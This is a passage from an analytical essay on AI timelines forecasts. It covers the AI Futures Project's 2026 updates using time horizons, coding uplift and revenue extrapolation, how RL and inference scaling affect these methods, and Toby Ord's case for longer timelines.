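The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The trend was faster on a new version of METR's tests, and newly tested systems such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5.

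Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new pace. The faster pace probably had a larger effect. If 11 doublings of equal length remained, cutting each from 5.5 months to 4 would save about 16 months.

Kokotajlo had expected growth to slow from about the end of 2025. The new results counted against this, so the update gave more weight to the RL-era trend. Nobody outside the companies knew whether RL had reached the point where it could no longer grow faster than total compute, so the results could not show what happens after that point.

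### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The group had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and forecasters disagree about how much easier it will become to double the horizon.

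The simplest uplift calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If present uplift is only 1.2, the same calculation gives about 33 months.

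The evidence for these inputs is weak. In surveys of Anthropic employees, average uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. That implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos being unusually far above the company's trend. Kokotajlo thought employees probably overestimated the benefit and chose a slower rate, partly because Lifland and another researcher expected a slower one. A METR study had found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

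The revenue method uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has risen about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect slower revenue growth and put the current rate at 5- to 7-fold a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

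All three methods gave similar dates, and the group's forecasts became slightly shorter. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be more confident. The agreement is some evidence against errors specific to one method, such as a badly chosen horizon requirement. But the same AI systems lengthened METR's horizons, made programmers faster and attracted paying customers. If a one-time expansion of RL accelerated all three trends, extrapolating them would produce three similar dates that were all too early.

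None of the methods separates pretraining, RL and inference. Uplift comes closest to measuring what AI can do at a cost that companies accept, because it reflects systems their programmers use. But those programmers may have larger inference budgets than most customers. Revenue depends on whether customers will pay, although it can also rise because customers buy more tokens for each task. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its revenue method ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of compute used for inference.

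The August update also corrected a related error. The earlier calibration assumed that AI was not yet speeding up research. As that assumption became less accurate, the calibration would have underestimated the growth in effective compute behind the growth in horizons, and so set the requirement for an automated coder too low. Leaving RL growth out of the calibration but including it in the projection would have the same effect.

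The group's website now shows the Epoch index instead of effective compute, partly because the idea that one quantity of training compute determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". But in the underlying forecast, each tenfold increase in effective compute still adds a constant number of points to the index.

### If RL stopped growing or inference became cheaper

Two hypothetical cases show how the methods differ. In the first, developers stop increasing RL compute but total training compute keeps growing as before. In the second, the price of inference falls tenfold overnight. The table shows what each method's equations imply in each case if forecasters leave their other assumptions unchanged.

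| Method | RL compute stops growing | Inference becomes ten times cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model with time horizons | No change until new horizons show a slower trend | The required effective compute stays the same, but the company can run more automated coders |
| AI Futures Model with coding uplift | No change until new estimates show slower growth | Uplift may jump, and forecasters could mistake the jump for a faster trend |
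| AI Futures Model with revenue | No change until revenue or the Epoch index slows | Unclear, because customers pay less per token but may buy many more |
| Compute-slowdown model | No change, because only total R&D compute matters | No change, because it excludes inference |

In the first case, every method would react late. Forecasters could lower the growth rate themselves but would have to estimate RL's contribution from other evidence. In the compute-slowdown model, stopping RL would matter only if it reduced total R&D spending.

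The second case would have some effect in the AI Futures Model, because the compute set aside for automated coders could run ten times as many of them. By default, useful work grows roughly as the square root of the number of coders working in parallel, so ten times as many would do about 3.2 times as much. The company's need for compute to run experiments would still limit how much research speeds up. In GATE, which has a separate input for inference compute, more efficient inference would also automate some tasks sooner.

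*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a rough sense of what the time-horizon calibration would miss. On GPQA Diamond, a larger model used about 111,000 inference tokens, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million to match it. If about 14 times the tokens are equivalent to ten times the training compute, ten times the tokens are equivalent to about 7 times the training compute. That is about ten months of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year. This ratio comes from one test, and MIRI found that extra inference stopped helping beyond some point.

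### Ord's case for longer timelines

Ord's work on RL implies that forecasts based on the recent trend are too early. If the gains RL can produce with little compute are nearly over and further progress depends mainly on longer reasoning, horizons should grow more slowly, and the most capable systems should cost more to run.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that the effects depend on where developers use the extra inference. If they mainly use it to serve customers, they pay for it on every task. If they use it in training, for example to produce better answers for later models to learn from, they can spread the cost over every later use. Short timelines are more plausible in the second case.

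The best reply is that a long-running trend can continue even as individual sources of growth run out, because developers find new ones. RL and longer reasoning took over when pretraining slowed after GPT-4, and pretraining may since have sped up again. A forecast of a slowdown based on the state of pretraining in early 2024 would have been wrong.

Evidence from other technologies gives this reply some support. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared ways of extrapolating progress in 62 technologies. Assuming steady exponential improvement over time worked almost as well as predicting costs from cumulative production. But production usually grows exponentially too, so the two methods rarely give different forecasts. Their forecasts would differ if an important input slowed sharply, which is the case that concerns Ord as well as Whitfill and colleagues.

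Progress in early 2026 cannot settle the dispute, because Ord had allowed for one or two more jumps from RL before the easy gains ended. Growth in horizons or uplift will be stronger evidence once RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute. If growth then stayed fast for a year or two without a steep rise in spending per task, Ord's argument would be much weaker. Even then, pretraining might be providing another temporary boost. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters behind the August update, mentions a rumored "pretraining overhang", presumably a backlog of pretraining gains that developers had not yet used. He thinks it might put progress in 2026 above trend, but the model does not precisely account for it.
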